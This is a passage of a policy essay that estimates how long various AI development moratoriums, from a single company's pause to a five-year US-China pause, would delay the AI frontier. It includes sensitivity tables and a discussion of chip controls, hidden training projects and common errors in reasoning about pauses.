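The tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies suggest that s is below 1. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late.

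At the institute's rate of a little over three months for each doubling of compute, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by about 1.3 months. Losing the smuggled fifth as well would bring the setback to about 2.8 months. If the whole loss fell within the year of the ban, the delay would rise from seven months to a little over eight in the first case and almost ten in the second.

It might not all fall within the year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find them data centres in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Smaller laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have fewer alternatives. China would therefore slow to half pace only if, in addition to the new chip rules, its developers depend heavily on American models.

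That dependence is strongest in Gan's model. In his calibration, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed once the two are level. A leader that kept up slightly more than 13 percent could stay ahead indefinitely, so China would never take the lead under an American ban with a c of 0.15. But Gan got the 13 percent by fitting his model to an assumed catch-up time of 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up 70 percent of normal speed after drawing level, as the earlier estimate based on compute suggests, they would soon overtake a leader with a c of 0.15.

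Extending the ban to two years adds nothing to the delay if China develops AI at full pace. If China goes at half pace, the extension raises the delay to 19 months, but China ends up ahead. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk from AI very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. AI Futures Project therefore recommends moving from American limits to international ones as early as possible. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland and his colleagues would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

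### The United States and China pause for five years

The pause in Plan A lasts five years. The best developer outside the rules is now a hidden project, and L is zero on the cautious assumption that the project starts with a copy of the best existing model. The estimated pace for a laboratory with 100,000 hidden chips is 0.2. At that pace, the project makes 12 months of normal progress in 60 months, so the frontier is 48 months late.

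If the project had only 10,000 chips, the delay would be about 54 months. A government that had hidden as many chips as a leading laboratory uses might reach 0.45, and the delay would fall to 33 months. That is still far longer than any delay an American law could achieve alone.

Whether a project could keep up these speeds for five years is much less certain. Its AI assistants would improve, but good ideas would get harder to find without more chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article advocating a hardwired pause, says that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the cheat would have to convince other countries that the chips were doing something like profitable inference. Better methods would reduce the number of chips needed over time, which is one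 reason not to set s at zero.

The pause might also end early. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. By then, the frontier would have been delayed by about 15 months instead of 17 if a hidden project had continued at a fifth of the normal pace. Each further month of the agreement adds about 0.8 months of delay, so a proposal that extends the agreement could add more delay than one that slightly improves inspections.

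### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the delay changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. For the ban on capability research, the central values have China continuing at full pace. The brackets give each input's range, and the delays are in the same order as the values in the brackets.

| Moratorium | Delay as c changes | Delay as L changes | Delay as s changes |
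|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays pretraining | None throughout (0.8 to 0.98) | None to 2–3 days (0 to 2 months) | 2–3 days to none (0.9 to 1) |
| US bans large runs | 7.0 to 3.6 months (0.3 to 0.7) | 4.0 to 6.6 months (4 to 12 months) | 6.6 months throughout (0.5 to 1) |
| US bans capability research | 7.0 months throughout (0 to 0.2) | 4.0 to 10.8 months (4 to 12 months) | 10.8 to 7.0 months (0.5 to 1) |
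| US and China pause | 48 months throughout (0 to 0.2) | 48 to 54 months (0 to 7 months) | 54 to 33 months (0.1 to 0.45) |

The upper value for China's lag, 12 months, comes from Amodei. Mathur reports that he puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. The lower value, four months, is close to Mozilla's estimate for open models.

For a ban on capability research, the size of the American lead affects the delay more than any other factor if Chinese developers continue at full pace. If they work at half pace, raising the lead from four months to 12 adds less than a month to the delay, so someone who is confident that they would slow down doesn't need a precise estimate of the lead.

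A stricter American law may also add less delay than its supporters expect. If China continues at full pace, banning all capability research instead of only large training runs raises the delay from 6.6 months to 7. If China slows to half pace, the stricter ban adds more than four months. Whether the stricter ban is worthwhile could therefore depend on American chip controls.

### Common errors

A model can launch late without much delay to AI progress, though people often treat the two as the same. Customers waited four months for Mythos, but c in the formula was close to 1, so the frontier was hardly delayed. ChinaTalk makes the same distinction and doesn't count longer safety testing before release as pacing.

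A rival's pace also changes during a pause, so an average s from a short pause may not hold for a longer one. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, an average s of 0.5. If the rival kept up that pace for two years, it would end six months ahead, and the frontier would be 18 months late. If it slowed to Gan's 13 percent after drawing level, it would end only about a month and a half ahead, and the frontier would be more than 22 months late. A rival that gained chips or customers from the pause might speed up, which would shorten the delay.

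How much secret training would shorten the delay from a moratorium depends on how fast the hidden project runs, so estimating the delay requires an estimate of how many chips the project has. The five-year agreement delays the frontier by four years if s is 0.2, but not at all if s is 1. Critics who expect secret training to make a moratorium useless usually assume, without saying so, that a hidden project would run at full speed.

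The first table gives the delay on the day the pause ends, and developers may recover part of it afterward. After a ban on large runs alone, they could soon make up nearly all of the 6.6 months. After a ban on capability research that left the frontier 10.8 months late, they might use stored chips to recover 6.5 months, leaving a delay of more than four. Comparing 6.6 with 10.8 therefore understates the difference between the two laws, at least if China runs at half pace. For the five-year agreement, I would trust the 48-month estimate only if the agreement also limited new chips.

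Finally, one company's pause is poor evidence about a general one. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so no company wants to slow down first. A pause that covered all of them would remove much of that disadvantage, and would leave no equal rival to keep advancing the frontier on schedule. A company's restraint on its own terms also doesn't show that it would accept a general pause. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.
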